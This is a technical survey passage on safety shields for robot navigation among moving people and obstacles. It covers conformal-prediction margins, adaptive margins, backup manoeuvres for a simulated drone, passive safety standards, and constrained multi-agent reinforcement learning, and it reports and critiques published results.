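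A shield can prevent some collisions even if it doesn't guarantee safety. Kim trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd and tested it in 500 episodes with 20 moving obstacles. Adding a barrier penalty during training reduced the collision rate from 19.4% to 15.6%. Adding a run-time shield to the original policy instead reduced the rate to 10.8%, and using both reduced it to 9.8%.

In that study, the run-time shield helped more than the training penalty. However, Kim's robot can change its velocity instantly, so the shield's model describes it much better than a sliding-disc model describes a walking humanoid. Park and colleagues do not report testing the finished DODGER policy with a shield. Such a test would show whether the mismatch is serious enough to justify leaving the shield out.

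## Mobile robots that predict pedestrians and keep a calibrated margin

DODGER's barrier assumed that each pedestrian would keep walking at the same velocity. A robot can use a better forecast, but people turn and stop without warning, so any forecast will sometimes be wrong. Avoiding every place a person might reach, the worst-case occupancy, would leave the robot very little room in a crowd. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, uses the errors of earlier forecasts to set a smaller margin.

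*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) presents a shield based on this idea. The shield forecasts where the other agents will go and draws a circle around each forecast position. Each circle is a prediction region, an area that should contain the agent's true position with a stated probability. The shield then alters the robot's actions to keep it out of the circles.

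### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a designer has recordings of 99 pedestrians that were not used to train the forecasting software. For each pedestrian, the software forecasts a position one step ahead, and the designer measures the distance between the forecast and the true position. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, the forecast error for her is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. A margin equal to the 95th smallest recorded error will therefore be large enough 95% of the time.

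In general, with *n* recorded errors and an allowed miss rate δ, the margin is the *p*th smallest error, where

$$p=\big\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\big\rceil .$$

The rule works for any forecasting method and any distribution of errors. A poor forecaster gets a large margin. But the 95% is an average over all pedestrians, so the margin may fail much more often for the few who run.

A robot that plans several steps ahead needs its margin to hold at every step. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) divides the allowed miss rate equally among the steps. For ten steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.5%. The chance that at least one margin fails is at most the sum of the ten chances, which is 5%.

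This takes more data. With 99 errors and a miss rate of 0.5%, the formula sets the margin to the 100th smallest error, which does not exist. The rule then makes the margin infinite, which leaves the robot no allowed path. The designer needs at least 199 errors for a finite margin, and with exactly 199 the margin for each step is the largest error recorded.

Equal division is also cautious, because a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly tends to be outside the margin at several steps in a row, and the sum counts each of those steps separately. Lindemann and colleagues set margins meant to contain three simulated pedestrians for all 20 steps in 95% of cases, and the margins did so in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%). They then used such margins to plan a simulated car's path through an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close in one of 100 runs, while the target allowed five.

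### A filter that stays close to the original policy

Strawn and colleagues started from GA3C-CADRL, a navigation policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Ten times a second, a recurrent network forecasts the other agents' positions over the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. The software also simulates where the original policy would take the robot in that time.

Let $\bar x_h$ be the robot's simulated position at step *h* under the original policy, $\hat x_h$ its position under the filter, $\hat y_h^{\,j}$ the forecast position of agent *j*, and $C_h$ the margin for that step. The filter is a second neural network, trained to solve

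$$\min\sum_{h=1}^{7}\lVert \bar x_h-\hat x_h\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat y_h^{\,j}-\hat x_h\rVert\ge C_h+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } h \text{ and } j .$$

The required distance ε is 0.5 m. If the margin is 0.2 m, the robot stays 0.7 m from the forecast position, which keeps it at least 0.5 m from the agent when the forecast is off by 0.2 m or less. The robot executes the first of the seven filtered actions, then repeats the calculation.

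Unlike the robot arm's shield, which solved its optimization problem again for every command, this filter learns approximate solutions in advance. Its training only penalizes breaking the distance rule, so the filter can still output an action that breaks it, and the guarantee does not cover those cases.

Strawn and colleagues also trained a filter for ORCA, a rule by which agents share responsibility for avoiding collisions. They tested each controller in 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, and the counts below appear to be totals for those runs.

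| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C-CADRL | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C-CADRL with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter cut the learned policy's collision rate from 4.9% to 1.0% and added less than a second to the journey. ORCA had too few collisions for the filter to make a measurable difference, but its timeouts fell by 44%. Strawn and colleagues give a 67% reduction as their main result, which may be an average over crowds of two, four and six. A filter that assumed errors follow a bell curve kept the robot further from others, but the robot took 10.1 seconds to reach the goal.

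The 1.0% collision rate does not confirm the guarantee, even though it matches the 1% risk that Strawn and colleagues chose. They divide that 1% over 80 steps, which leaves 0.0125% per step and requires at least 7,999 calibration samples for a finite margin. They collected 1,000, so their rule should have made every margin infinite. The margins they plot are finite, so the experiment must have used a looser calculation.

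### When the robot changes what people do

The ranking argument works only if new errors come from the same source as the recorded ones. When the filter makes the robot swerve, a pedestrian may stop, step aside, or dodge in the same direction. Recordings made without the filter do not contain these reactions, so margins calculated from them may not hold once the filter is on. Recording new data with the filter on would produce new margins, which would change the robot's behaviour and therefore people's reactions again.

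Strawn et al. and Lindemann et al. explicitly assume that the robot's actions do not alter how others move. Lindemann et al. argue that this is roughly true of a car that drives conservatively, but concede that it may fail when a robot gets too close to someone. They suggest larger margins that would remain valid if others changed their behaviour by up to a chosen amount, but the designer would have to guess that amount.

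The other agents in the tests by Strawn and colleagues did react, because each ran its own collision-avoidance policy. To check the assumption, the researchers grouped runs by how close the agents came to one another. Forecast errors were nearly the same in every group except the one where agents stayed at least 3.5 m apart, which had few runs. But this compares close encounters with distant ones, and the objection is about runs with and without the filter. A more relevant result is that the agents' true positions were inside the margins 99% of the time with the filter running. The filter evidently did not disturb these simulated agents much, but they may be a poor guide to how people react to a robot.

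### Margins that adapt

One reply is to keep measuring errors while the robot moves. In *adaptive* conformal prediction, the margin grows after a miss and shrinks after a success. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, update each margin *C* by the rule

$$C\leftarrow C+\gamma\,(m-\delta),$$

where *m* is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. With δ and γ both at 0.1, a miss adds 9 cm and a success removes 1 cm. The margin settles only when there are nine successes for every miss, which is the intended 10% miss rate. If people start to behave less predictably, misses become more frequent and the margin widens, whether or not the robot caused the change. Yao and colleagues run three versions with different values of γ and favour whichever has recently worked best.

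The guarantee that comes with such rules covers only a long-run average. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, take each margin from the last 30 errors and adjust the miss rate λ used to select it. Over *T* steps, the average probability that the margin holds is at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{\lambda_0+\alpha}{\alpha T},$$

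where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value of λ and α the learning rate. They use δ = 0.05 and α = 0.0008. If λ starts at 0.05, the last term is 63.5/*T*, so over the first 100 steps the guarantee promises only 31.5%. The term takes 6,350 steps to fall to one percentage point. A robot could also meet the average and still have most of its misses in the few seconds when people are closest.

Sheng and colleagues tested their margins in a shield for a simulated robot moving on a grid among pedestrians who followed recorded real paths. With 65 pedestrians outside a university building, the robot kept a safe distance 87.2% of the time without a shield, 94.3% with a shield that treated the forecasts as exact, and 96.7% with margins added. Most of the improvement came from using forecasts rather than from adding margins. In a scene with 200 pedestrians, the figures were 89.5%, 93.1% and 95.1%, and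 the average journey lengthened from 40 to 74 seconds. The shield with margins met its 95% target in every scene, but recorded pedestrians cannot react to a robot, so these tests do not show whether it would meet the target among people who do.

### CoCoNav

Adaptive margins can also become infinite. With 30 stored errors, the rule that Sheng and colleagues use requires the 31st smallest error once λ drops below 1/31, and no such error exists. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) saw this happen repeatedly when they ran a controller with adaptive margins in a crowd whose behaviour had shifted.

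CoCoNav, their own system, also updates its margins as it goes, using a rule that responds to both the latest miss and the accumulated excess of misses. It differs more in how it uses the margins, because its planner penalizes entering them but does not forbid it, and so always produces a path. The software then checks the path against the margins at all twelve forecast steps. If the path fails, the robot checks a set of backup manoeuvres, such as slowing down, holding or braking while turning, and chooses among those that pass. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

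CoCoNav's guarantee counts these failures. The fraction of steps on which the robot is too close to someone is at most

$$\delta+r_T+\text{(fraction of steps with an undetected pedestrian or no certified action)} .$$

The last fraction could be large in a dense crowd, and Guo and colleagues do not report it. The term $r_T$ shrinks slowly as the run gets longer, roughly halving between 100 and 10,000 steps.

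CoCoNav was tested in simulation in a 10 m by 10 m area. Pedestrians walked towards the robot, across its path or in mixed directions, and each of these three flows had ten trials at each crowd size. The table combines the results from the three flows and compares CoCoNav with MPPI, a controller that simulates many random paths and averages the best. A trial counts as a success if the robot arrives in time, even if it has hit someone.

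| Pedestrians | MPPI: successes | MPPI: trials with a collision | CoCoNav: successes | CoCoNav: trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 of 30 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 of 30 | 4 | 27 of 30 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 of 30 | 20 | 26 of 30 | 1 |

CoCoNav had two collisions in 90 trials, so its true collision rate could still be as high as about 8%. It had two more in a separate set of ten trials with eight pedestrians walking in mixed directions. The controller with adaptive margins had one collision in that setting, but it reached the goal in time only twice. With eight oncoming pedestrians, that controller took over 100 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never arrived in time.

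The check itself modestly increased the robot's average closest distance to a pedestrian, from 0.52 m to 0.56 m, and added two seconds of travel. Guo and colleagues describe which way the pedestrians walked, but not whether they tried to avoid the robot.

### Simulating the crowd's reaction

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, include people's reactions to the robot in the calibration. Their robot first plans a path as if its forecasts were exact. It then runs several simulations of the crowd responding to that plan and measures its forecast errors. The robot uses those errors to set the margins and plans again. It can repeat the cycle until the plan stops changing, at which point the margins fit the behaviour that the plan produces.

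In 100 test runs with ten people, an average of 93% of the people's five-step paths stayed inside these margins. The average was 85% for margins calibrated beforehand on a crowd with no robot in it, so ignoring the robot made the margins less reliable, though both figures exceed the 75% that the method guarantees. The better margins did not make the robot's journeys safer. It reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs with the new method, and in 99% with both the old method and plain ORCA. The test was probably too easy to separate the three methods.

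The formal guarantee against collisions depends on the sum of the miss rates for every person at every step. With a 5% miss rate, ten people and five steps, the sum is 250%, so there is no guarantee. A 95% guarantee would need a miss rate of 0.1% for each margin, which takes at least 999 prediction errors for calibration.

The method also needs a simulator whose people react as real people do. The simulator met this condition almost perfectly in these tests, because ORCA controlled both the people in the robot's internal simulations and the people it met. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why a single cycle was enough, and they expect real crowds to need more cycles.

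### Crowds that behave differently from those in training

Yao and colleagues use adaptive margins during training instead of in a shield. Their policy receives the forecasts and margins as inputs. It learns in a constrained Markov decision process that limits intrusion into the margins of the next two steps. They trained it with PPO-Lagrangian among 20 simulated people in a 12 m by 12 m area. The people used ORCA to avoid each other but ignored the robot.

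They then changed the crowd without retraining the policy. In one test, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In another, everyone followed the *social force* model, in which people repel one another like charged particles. In a third, people walked in tight groups. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Crowd | Forecasts only | Margins as input | Margins as input and cost |
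|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 7.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Some people hurrying | 25.8 | 23.0 | 12.8 |
| Social force model | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Groups | 28.9 | 16.9 | 5.7 |

The cost more than halved collisions in the original crowd and reduced them by nearly as much when some people hurried. It also raised the robot's average time to the goal from 13.4 to 17.5 seconds. The social force crowd was easier for every learned policy, so a change in crowd behaviour does not always make performance worse.

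A policy trained among cooperative people comes to depend on their cooperation, much as a policy trained behind a shield comes to depend on the shield. Yao and colleagues tested this by training a second set of policies among people who avoided the robot. These policies collided in 0.9% of runs with similar people, but in 49.5% of runs with people who ignored the robot. The policies trained among people who ignored the robot collided in 2.9% of runs with such people and in 0.1% of runs with people who gave way.

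The three changed crowds were fairly mild. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) tests the same method in harder crowds, again with 20 people, and compares it with its own method, which replaces the circles with ellipses because forecasts can be much less accurate in one direction than in another. If errors reach 0.9 m lengthways but only 0.3 m sideways, an ellipse covers them with a third of the circle's area. The new method's training also sets the penalty by the worst 5% of recent episodes instead of the average. The figures are again percentages of runs with a collision.

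| Crowd | Yao and colleagues' method | Ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 11–12 people crossing the route at about 1.8 m/s | 26.8 | 21.4 |
| 10–14 people merging into the route | 19.9 | 13.3 |
| Most people speeding up during the run | 30.1 | 24.3 |

Ellipses helped, but both methods' collision rates remained well above their original levels. Some collisions may have been unavoidable, since many of the people moved faster than the robot's top speed of 1 m/s.

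The margins also adapted too slowly. In the crossing crowd, the circles for the next step contained 88% of true positions at step 10, 52% at step 40 and 91% at step 80, against a target of 90%. The update rule may explain the drop. If errors suddenly grow by half a metre and each miss adds 9 cm, the margin needs six steps to catch up. At a quarter of a second per step, that takes 1.5 seconds, and a person moving at 1.8 m/s covers 2.7 m in that time. A cap of 1 m on the margins, meant to keep them usable for navigation, also removes the formal guarantee.

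### The freezing robot problem

Larger margins make misses rarer but leave less room to move. The controller with adaptive margins that timed out in CoCoNav's tests had this problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) argues that better forecasts would not solve it, because freezing has little to do with the forecasts for individual people or the uncertainty of those forecasts. The paper counts needless evasive manoeuvres as freezing, as well as stopping.

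Four people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide. Each person is 0.5 m wide, which leaves 1 m of free space, divided into five gaps of 0.2 m. The robot is 0.6 m wide. Even with a margin of zero and a perfect forecast of where the four would walk if the robot were not there, the planner finds no gap it can use. Yet the four could open a gap of up to 1 m by moving closer together, as people in corridors often do for each other. The planner misses that path because it predicts the people's movements as if they would not respond to the robot.

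The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) presents a probabilistic model in which everyone has a goal and helps to avoid collisions. The robot can then choose a path that is safe only because others will probably make room. Huang and colleagues' method does this only in part. Its simulated people respond to the robot's plan, but it uses their responses only to set the margins and takes its forecasts from a model that uses only past movements. CoCoNav's planner can propose a path through a margin, but a later check will reject the path if the forecasts leave no room.

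Relying on people to make room brings back the danger that Yao and colleagues measured, because the policies that collided in half of their runs had learned among people who gave way. Yao and colleagues point out that someone looking at a phone may not notice the robot. A robot that relies on cooperation therefore has to recognize when a person is not going to move, while it still has time to stop.

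## A drone among traffic that yields and traffic that does not

Stopping protects a robot only if nothing then runs into it. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) tests a simulated drone under two opposite assumptions. In some tests, moving obstacles never hit a stopped drone. In others, they never give way, so stopping in their path is dangerous.

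The drone flies with NavRL, a navigation policy trained among still and moving obstacles. Hu left the policy unchanged and added a shield. The shield starts from worst-case occupancy, which is every place an obstacle could reach under assumed limits on its speed and acceleration. The conformal margins used around pedestrians do not start from this worst case.

### A way out before every action

At each step of 1/62 of a second, the shield simulates the drone briefly following NavRL's command and then switching to a *backup manoeuvre*, such as braking. It accepts this plan if the drone avoids walls and all worst-case occupancy until it enters a *terminal safe set*, and then stays in that set until the simulation ends at 2.19 seconds. The drone executes the first step of an accepted plan and stores the rest. If the plan fails, the shield checks the backup manoeuvre alone. If that fails too,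 the drone continues with the last plan that passed.

A drone that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one, as long as the assumptions about the obstacles hold. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) makes the same argument for a robot arm whose stored plans all end in a full stop. Other machines need different terminal sets. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes vehicles that come to rest in a safe location and a spacecraft that settles into one of a set of safe orbits.

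The shield must also allow for obstacles that it is not tracking. Hu's drone detects obstacles within 4 m and tracks at most the five nearest. Its plan has to stay far enough inside the 4 m range that an untracked obstacle could not reach the drone even at top speed. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to blind corners. Its shield treats all hidden space as occupied and expands that space at the top speed assumed for obstacles. If that speed is 1.5 m/s and the robot needs 2 seconds to stop, the robot must assume that something could come 3 m out of the hidden area, so it slows down before the corner even when nothing is in sight.

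### Why a long look ahead blocks the drone

For an obstacle that the drone is tracking, Hu's worst-case occupancy starts with the line the obstacle would follow at its present velocity. The shield widens this line in every direction by

$$\rho(t)=\varepsilon+\varepsilon_v t+\tfrac12\,\bar a\,t^2 ,$$

where *t* is the time ahead, ε and $\varepsilon_v$ allow for errors in the measured position and velocity, and $\bar a$ is the largest acceleration assumed possible. It then removes any points that the obstacle could not reach at its top speed.

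If $\bar a$ is 1 m/s², the last term is 0.5 m after one second and 2.4 m after 2.19 seconds. The occupied region can then be 4.8 m wide before the shield adds the sizes of the drone and the obstacle. Hu's test corridors are 2 to 3 m wide, so the region around one obstacle can block the whole passage.

Looking further ahead makes this worse because such regions grow until they fill the entire environment, as Fraichard (2015) points out in *Motion Safety with People*. The result looks like the freezing robot problem, although here growing uncertainty is the direct cause.

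Worst-case occupancy matters only until the drone reaches its terminal safe set, because after that nothing should be able to hit it. Hu calls the time before the drone reaches this set the *exposure window*. Its length depends on where the drone can be safe, which depends on whether traffic yields.

### If traffic yields

If obstacles avoid a stopped drone, the drone can hover safely anywhere clear of walls, and any plan can end with braking. Stopping from cruising speed takes about 1.24 seconds, and the acceleration term grows to 0.77 m in that time.

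In a simulated crowd, NavRL alone completed 95.5% of its flights and had 39 collisions. With the worst-case shield, it had no collisions but completed only 83.1% of its flights, so the shield prevented more successful flights than collisions.

When Hu replaced simple braking with a learned backup manoeuvre, completion rose only to 83.4%. The drone's thrust and maximum tilt largely determine how fast it can stop, and in just over a second it cannot move far enough sideways to escape the occupied region.

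### If traffic keeps coming

If traffic does not yield, the drone needs a refuge outside the area the traffic passes through. Hu gives every shield a map of this area in advance. A drone in an unfamiliar building would have to map the area while flying, and Derajić warns that a terminal set computed for one environment may not be valid in another.

Hu tested four scenes of this kind. In *Side Pocket*, an obstacle shuttles along a corridor with a recessed bay where the drone can wait. In the others, obstacles cross the drone's path, stop and start, or change how they move partway through the flight. NavRL alone completed 76.22% of its flights and had 137 collisions. The percentages are consistent with 144 flights per scene, or 576 in all, and with 106 of the collisions occurring in *Side Pocket*.

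The worst-case shield again prevented every collision, but it did so by keeping the drone out of the traffic, and now almost no flights succeeded. The drone never completed the task with simple braking as the backup, and it completed only 0.69% of flights, or about four, with the learned backup.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three shields in a similar hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. Two of the shields checked whether the robot could start its backup at once or after a single step. They sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached its goal. The third shield, gatekeeper, searched for the latest time the robot could still switch to the backup. With this shield, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left the pocket and reached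 the goal.

Gatekeeper searched up to 10 seconds ahead, which was practical because the obstacle moved at a steady speed. If the obstacle could accelerate unpredictably at up to 1 m/s², its position after 10 seconds would be uncertain by 50 m. Hu's version of gatekeeper, which allowed for unpredictable acceleration and used simple braking as its backup, completed no flights in *Side Pocket*.

### Adjusting the assumed acceleration

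Most obstacles accelerate at far less than 1 m/s² most of the time. Hu's shield therefore measures how they move and adjusts its bound during the flight. Whenever it accepts a plan, it records each obstacle's predicted path, then calculates what acceleration would explain the obstacle's departure from that path. If an obstacle is 0.2 m off its predicted path after one second, that acceleration is 2 × 0.2 / 1² = 0.4 m/s², ignoring sensor error.

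The shield then updates the bound *q*, which serves as $\bar a$, by the same kind of rule as the adaptive margins around pedestrians,

$$q\leftarrow q+\eta\,(m-\alpha),$$

and keeps it between 0 and 1 m/s². Here *m* is the share of newly finished records in which the obstacle exceeded the bound, α is the intended share, and η sets the size of the adjustment. In the non-yielding tests, α is 0.01 and η is 0.5. If every record is a miss, the bound rises by 0.495 m/s². If none is, it falls by 0.005, so it takes about 100 steps without a miss, or 1.6 seconds, to undo such a rise.

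Because the rule adjusts an acceleration rather than a distance, a single number sets the width of the occupied region at every moment of the plan. The records come from the drone's own flights, so they show how obstacles react to it. For example, an obstacle that has waited for a stopped drone may start moving again as soon as the drone leaves.

Hu keeps separate bounds for obstacles moving slower and faster than 0.5 m/s, because a nearly stationary obstacle may suddenly start moving, while a fast one mostly keeps its course. In the yielding crowd, a single bound for both groups was too low for the slow obstacles, which exceeded it in 59% of cases.

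The table shows completion in the four non-yielding scenes. None of these versions had a collision.

| Acceleration bound | Check for obstacles until | Backup | Flights completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 m/s² | Refuge reached | Simple | 0.00% |
| Fixed at 1 m/s² | Refuge reached | Learned | 0.69% |
| Fixed, from earlier flights | Refuge reached | Learned | 13.19% |
| Adjusted online | Refuge reached | Simple | 38.54% |
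| Adjusted online | 2.19 seconds | Learned | 48.44% |
| Adjusted online, one bound for all obstacles | Refuge reached | Learned | 67.53% |
| Adjusted online, separate bounds | Refuge reached | Learned | 75.69% |

The bounds based on earlier flights were too high for the drone to enter most corridors because those flights included sudden reversals. The bounds were 0.96 m/s² for slow obstacles and 0.68 m/s² for fast ones. An online bound can rise after a reversal and fall again once the obstacle moves steadily, which gives the drone a chance to cross.

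When traffic yielded, the online bounds raised completion in the crowd to 95.6%, almost the same as NavRL alone, and still without collisions. Completion recovered much less in other scenes. In a corridor, the shielded drone completed 20.4% of flights, compared with 32.0% for NavRL alone. In an open area, it completed 57.5%, compared with 88.0%. The fixed bound of 1 m/s² gave slightly higher completion there than the online bounds, at 62.7%.

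### Learning the backup manoeuvre

The learned backup made little difference in the yielding crowd, but it nearly doubled completion in non-yielding traffic once the bounds were adjusted online. The largest gain was in *Side Pocket*, where completion rose from zero to 63.9%. It had been zero because a drone that can only brake in a straight line cannot turn into the bay, however accurately it predicts the shuttle.

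Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, had already trained a backup policy for a robot arm to evade moving obstacles. Every tenth of a second, their software simulated the arm's intended action followed by a series of evasive movements. If the simulation ended in a collision, the arm executed the backup policy's action instead.

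To test the backup, they gave the arm a task policy that chose random actions, and measured the average time until a collision. The learned backup in the table uses a two-second lookahead.

| Moving hazard | No backup | Braking | Learned backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects on fixed orbits | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | over 2,000 s |
| Balls thrown at the arm | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 160.3 s |
| A person reaching for random points | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 72.3 s |

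Every collision in the braking tests involved a moving obstacle, since a stopped arm cannot hit itself or the table. The learned backup helped least around the person, because the simulation relied on a guess about the person's next target. When Kiemel and colleagues made the person's movements predictable, the average time without a collision rose to over 2,000 seconds. In the tests with balls, simulating three seconds ahead instead of two reduced the average to 116 seconds, because a new ball could come from a different direction than the simulated one.

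The balls could also reach any part of the arm's workspace, so the arm had no terminal safe set. A learned backup can lower the risk in such a workspace, but no plan can end in a state that is guaranteed to stay safe.

Kiemel and colleagues cite earlier learned backups, including one for a four-legged robot. They trained their own backup separately from the task, so the same backup could protect an arm learning to reach for points or to throw balls through moving hoops. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a backup to reach a small certified set from as many starting states as possible, which enlarges the region where a shield can let the task policy act.

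Hu trained the drone's backup network using the same check that the shield uses in flight. The network first imitated manoeuvres that had passed the check. It then learned to keep a sufficient margin, reach the refuge quickly and make progress towards the goal, with progress counted only if the plan passed. Training used many different acceleration bounds so that the network can adapt as the bound changes. In flight, it generates several manoeuvres, such as moving forwards, sidestepping into the bay or retreating, each ending with braking in the refuge. The shield checks them in parallel.

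### Comparison with a reactive shield

NavRL, as Xu and colleagues first presented it, already had a simpler shield. The shield calculates which velocities would lead to a collision if each obstacle kept its current velocity, then chooses the nearest velocity outside that set. In a test with only moving obstacles, it reduced average collisions per run from 2.70 to 0.85. When still obstacles were added, it reduced them from 4.60 to 2.10. The shield reacts to current velocities and does not check whether the drone will still be able to avoid a collision afterwards.

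Hu compared a reactive shield of this kind with the new one in the non-yielding scenes. The percentages are completed flights.

| Method | *Side Pocket* | Crossing | Stop and go | Changed motion | All scenes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavRL alone | 26.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 76.22% | 137 |
| Reactive shield | 94.4% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 97.9% | 97.22% | 10 |
| Gatekeeper, bound of 0.25 m/s² | 0.0% | 91.0% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 54.69% | 0 |
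| Hu's shield | 63.9% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 57.6% | 75.69% | 0 |

Over 576 flights, the reactive shield completed about 124 more than Hu's and had 10 more collisions. An operator of small drones in an empty warehouse might prefer the reactive shield, but one flying near people might not. The reactive shield's results also depend on its settings. With a radius of 0.40 m instead of 0.60 m, it had 46 collisions and completed 92.01% of flights.

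It did much worse in a separate set of two-dimensional simulations. It cut collisions with moving obstacles from 343 to 29 but raised collisions with walls from 1 to 201, because swerving away from one hazard sent the robot into another. It completed 72.22% of these runs. Hu's shield checks the whole escape manoeuvre, so it completed more of them (82.22%) and again had no collisions when traffic did not yield.

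Gatekeeper's results depend heavily on the assumed acceleration. Its check covers the full 2.19 seconds, so with a bound of 0.50 m/s², each obstacle's region can grow to 2.4 m across, and the drone completed no flights in any scene. Halving the bound let the drone through the easier corridors but made the predictions wrong more often.

### Why zero collisions is not a guarantee

Hu proves that the drone will not collide with a moving obstacle if sensor and flight errors stay within their limits, the terminal set is safe, and every tracked obstacle stays inside its predicted region until the drone reaches that set. An obstacle that leaves its region before then causes a *plan miss*. In the non-yielding tests, this happened with 17.02% of accepted plans, so the proof did not apply to them.

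The drone had no collisions partly because it rarely follows a plan for long. It flies an average of 1.7 steps, or 27 milliseconds, before switching to a new plan, while the exposure window lasts about 90 steps. Most misses occur late in a plan, after the drone has replaced it. An *execute miss*, in which an obstacle leaves its region during a step the drone flies, occurred at a rate of 0.093%. Even an execute miss may not cause a collision, because the obstacle may leave its region on the side away from the drone.

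Frequent replanning helps only while new plans pass the check. If an obstacle swerves and no new plan passes, the drone has to continue with the old one, including its later steps, where predictions are least reliable.

The rule that adjusts the bound does not close this gap. It limits the long-run share of misses for individual obstacles to the sum of three terms: the intended 1%, the share of updates in which the bound hits its ceiling of 1 m/s², and a small term that shrinks over time. The bound hit the ceiling in about 19% of updates, which raises the limit to roughly 20%. The measured share of misses was 10.02%. Some obstacles also accelerated at more than 1 m/s², exceeding the assumed worst case. With the learned backup and the bound fixed at 1 m/s², 0.31% of plans still had a miss.

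Zero collisions in 576 flights is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.5%, even if the flights were independent. Hu describes the result as statistical rather than as an unconditional guarantee, and has not yet tested the shield on a physical drone.

### When stopping is enough

Hu's yielding tests rely on passive safety, which requires only that a robot has stopped before any contact. Fraichard defends this standard, arguing that nobody can guarantee complete safety among people without paralysing the robot. His motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." If every moving object met the standard, there would be no collisions, because a collision requires at least one moving object. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that people also try to avoid collisions.

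In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) treat a stationary robot as never at fault. They give the example of a car on a motorway surrounded by others moving at the same speed. Any of those drivers could deliberately cause a crash, and no planner could rule it out.

Stopping is often enough to keep people safe around industrial arms. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a mode in the standard ISO 10218-2 that requires the arm to stop before a person can reach it. Bumping into the stopped arm is then much like bumping into a table.

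However, a stopped arm can still hurt someone it has trapped. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher for a person who could move freely than for one clamped by the robot. Their shield checks whether a contact could trap part of the body and limits the arm's energy accordingly. Unlike passive safety, it allows the arm to keep moving near people as long as any contact would be gentle enough.

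Passive safety is a poor standard where others cannot or will not avoid a stopped robot, as with the thrown balls or the shuttle in Hu's corridor. The stricter passive friendly standard leaves others room to brake, but Vaskov and colleagues point out that such standards depend on assumptions about how others respond, including their reaction times. Mitsch and colleagues define a version of passive safety for robots with limited sensors. Under it, a robot might be responsible for collisions at its front and sides but not from behind, which is reasonable only if whoever approaches from behind can see the robot and stop.

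Passive safety therefore suits places where others can notice a stopped robot in time, have room to go around it and will come to little harm if they touch it. A hovering drone may not meet the last condition, even among careful people, because its propellers keep spinning.

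## Teams of learning agents under shared safety constraints

When several robots learn together in one warehouse, each robot is a reacting hazard for the others. Unlike the shuttle in Hu's corridor, which follows the same rule on every flight, each robot's behaviour changes with every training update. If a robot learns to pass in front of a cautious teammate, that teammate may later stop waiting for it.

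A robot cannot check a shared safety constraint by itself. For example, entering a junction is safe only if no other robot enters at the same time, and that depends on the other robots' policies.

### A budget that two robots share

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, model such a team as a constrained Markov game. At each step the game is in a state *s*, and each of *n* agents chooses an action from its own policy. The joint action **a** determines the probabilities of the next state and a reward *R* that the whole team shares. Agent *i* also incurs a cost $C^i$ and has its own budget $c^i$. With one cost per agent, the team looks for the joint policy π that solves

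$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le c^i\ \text{ for every agent } i .$$

Only the agent's own action appears in its cost, but the other agents still affect that cost because their actions change the state.

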